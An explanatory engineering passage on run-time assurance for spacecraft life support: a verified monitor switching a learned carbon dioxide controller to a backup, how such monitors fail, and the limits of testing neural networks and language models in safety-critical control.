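Some controllers are too complex to verify fully, especially those that learn from data. Run-time assurance pairs such a controller with a simple, verified monitor that switches control to a safe backup if the system nears a limit. This is one way to meet requirement 4.3.5, because it contains bad software behaviour without requiring proof that it can never happen.

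Suppose a learned controller adjusts the air flow through a carbon dioxide remover to save power. The cabin holds 100 cubic metres and four people, who add 0.72 mmHg an hour. The backup ignores the learned controller and runs the fan at a fixed 50 cubic metres an hour, which would bring the level down to about 1.4 mmHg. The limit is 3 mmHg. (The equipment figures are illustrative.)

1. The learned controller chooses an air flow.
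2. Every minute, the monitor compares the carbon dioxide reading with a switching point of 2.3 mmHg.
3. If the reading is higher, the monitor disconnects the learned controller and starts the backup.
4. The monitor checks that the fan has reached its speed and that the level responds as expected. If not, it starts a spare remover and alerts the crew.
5. The backup stays in control until the crew or the ground have found out what went wrong.

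The switching point has to be below the limit because the level can keep rising after the switch. Suppose the sensor reads 0.2 mmHg too low, so the true level is 2.5 mmHg when the switch begins. A crew member has just started half an hour of hard exercise, which raises the crew's output to about 1.7 mmHg an hour. If the switch takes ten minutes and nothing is removed meanwhile, the level reaches 2.8 mmHg. It peaks at about 2.9 mmHg as the exercise ends and then falls, but a switching point of 2.8 mmHg would have been too late.

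A cautious switching point also makes the monitor switch to the backup more often. Even with the fan at 50 cubic metres an hour, a half-hour exercise session that began at 2.0 mmHg would raise the level to about 2.3. The learned controller therefore has to clean the air in advance, or the monitor will replace it almost every time someone exercises. A better sensor or a faster backup would let designers reduce the number of switches by safely raising the switching point.

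### How the monitor can fail

The monitor does not need to understand why the learned controller chose a particular air flow. It does need to be right about the present carbon dioxide level, how fast that level can rise, how long the switch takes, and whether the backup can recover from there. An error in any of these can defeat it:

- **A shared sensor.** If both programs use one sensor and it sticks at 2.0 mmHg, the controller has no reason to increase the flow and the monitor has no reason to step in.
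- **Shared equipment.** A backup program that drives the same broken fan is no backup. It needs a second fan or remover.
- **A wrong assumption.** If a second person starts exercising just as the first finishes, the level reaches the 3 mmHg limit. Two people exercising together would push it over.
- **An unwatched hazard.** The controller might save power by leaving still air around a sleeping crew member while the sensor across the cabin reads normal.
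- **A change in the ship.** A leak can make the carbon dioxide reading improve, as in the digital twin example, so a separate pressure monitor has to catch it.

The benefit of pairing a learned controller with a monitor depends on the two failing independently. If the controller makes a dangerous choice once in 100 days and the monitor misses one such choice in 1,000, a dangerous choice gets past the monitor once in 100,000 days. If a sensor fault that defeats both occurs once in 10,000 days, the combined rate is about ten times higher, and a better controller will barely reduce it.

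Run-time assurance also needs a safe state to switch to. Running a fan faster is nearly always harmless, but during an engine burn or a docking, the simple backup may be as dangerous as the controller it replaces. Designers therefore have to verify the backup separately for each phase of flight.

### Learned controllers and language models

NASA's test criteria are hard to apply to a neural network. Coverage tests work because engineers write decisions into the code as conditions. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the network's decisions depend on values learned in training. A few test inputs could run every line of that code without revealing much about how the network would respond to an unfamiliar fault. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025), a survey of artificial intelligence in space, lists the verification of autonomous decisions among the field's open challenges.

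Large language models add further difficulties because they may diagnose the same readings differently when the wording changes, and their fluent explanations may not reflect how they reached the answer. General-purpose models have become far more capable since 2025, which makes them more useful for faults that no procedure covers. But a higher average score does not establish how often a model will be dangerously wrong on a particular ship. Each new version needs new tests, even if it is better overall.

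Recent systems tend to surround the language model with conventional software. *AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a robotic lander that might one day look for life on an icy moon. Language models interpret the scene and help choose where to take samples. A state machine, which moves between defined steps by fixed rules, carries out the work. A separate program compares the robot's behaviour with a physical model to find faults, and its results guide recovery actions such as retrying a step or recalibrating a damaged arm. The team tried the system on a lander testbed at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

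This is evidence that language models can be useful inside a conservative control system, but not that they are ready to run life support. Accepting more risk makes sense for the lander because it has a limited battery and long gaps in contact, so waiting in a safe state could use up its whole mission. A failed decision there loses a sample or a robot, whereas the same failure rate in a cabin could kill people.

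In a cautious design, the model could propose a diagnosis and suggest checks, but it could choose only from responses that engineers had already verified. Ordinary software would check each proposal against the ship's current state. The model would have no direct connection to valves or switches.

There are two serious objections to keeping such a model as an adviser. First, once the crew approve its advice out of habit, the model is in control in practice, so its errors still matter. Second, an adviser is useless when nobody can respond to it. If the crew are unconscious and the model has correctly identified an unusual fault, they could die because it isn't allowed to act.

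The first objection is a reason to test the adviser and crew together, with some wrong recommendations included. Designers can partly answer the second by letting the model start actions from a short list of reversible ones when the crew do not respond and the fixed rules provide no further action. Evidence for giving the model more authority would have to be gathered without risk. For example, the model could run in "shadow mode", recording what it would have done while people and conventional software stayed in charge. At the station's average of 29 Class 2 alarms a year, three years would give 87 cases. If the model made no dangerous choice in any of them, the upper bound on its rate of dangerous choices would still be 3.4%, so engineers would need many more cases from simulators and test habitats.

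### Faults that nobody has listed

Every kind of evidence so far depends on people anticipating what might happen, so an unforeseen fault will be missing from the hazard analysis, the model and the tests. NASA-STD-8719.29 calls for recovery from potentially catastrophic faults "identified during system development or mission operations", whereas HEOMD-003 omits that qualification. NASA acknowledges in both documents that some faults will be impossible to detect or isolate in time.

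Engineers can at least estimate how incomplete their list of fault types is. The Good–Turing method divides the number of fault types seen exactly once by the total number of faults recorded. If a test habitat has had 40 faults and 10 were of a type seen only once, the chance that the next will be of a new type is about 25%. The estimate assumes that future conditions resemble past ones, so it may be too low for equipment that is wearing out. Engineers also can't use it to predict whether the new fault will be dangerous.

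Automated responses can be designed around effects, which are fewer than causes. Software can start a spare carbon dioxide remover when the gas builds up, or close the valves that lead overboard when pressure falls, without first identifying the cause. This works when the same response is safe for every likely cause. It can go wrong when different causes require opposite actions. For example, adding gas keeps the crew conscious during a leak, but could feed a fire if the gas is oxygen.

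Another option is to make the backup different from the main system. NASA notes that identical backups can be ineffective when a system fails because of conditions nobody anticipated. A carbon dioxide remover that uses disposable chemical canisters would keep working if contaminated air ruined the reusable absorbent beds in both main units. But the canisters add mass and run out, and every extra system brings faults of its own. Bayt warns that the complexity added by failure tolerance can reduce overall safety.

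The last reply is to keep enough time and options for people to work out the problem. Larger buffers slow the effects of a fault, and a system that degrades predictably when damaged gives the crew warning. Spare cables, portable sensors and access to the equipment let them try fixes that no procedure covers, as the station's crew did when they bypassed the failed power monitor in 2007. Engineers can test this capacity without predicting the actual fault by giving a crew and their software a problem new to both and measuring how long they can keep the cabin safe. Passing would not prove that they could handle every surprise, but if a crew repeatedly ran out of time, the ship would need larger buffers before anyone flew in it.
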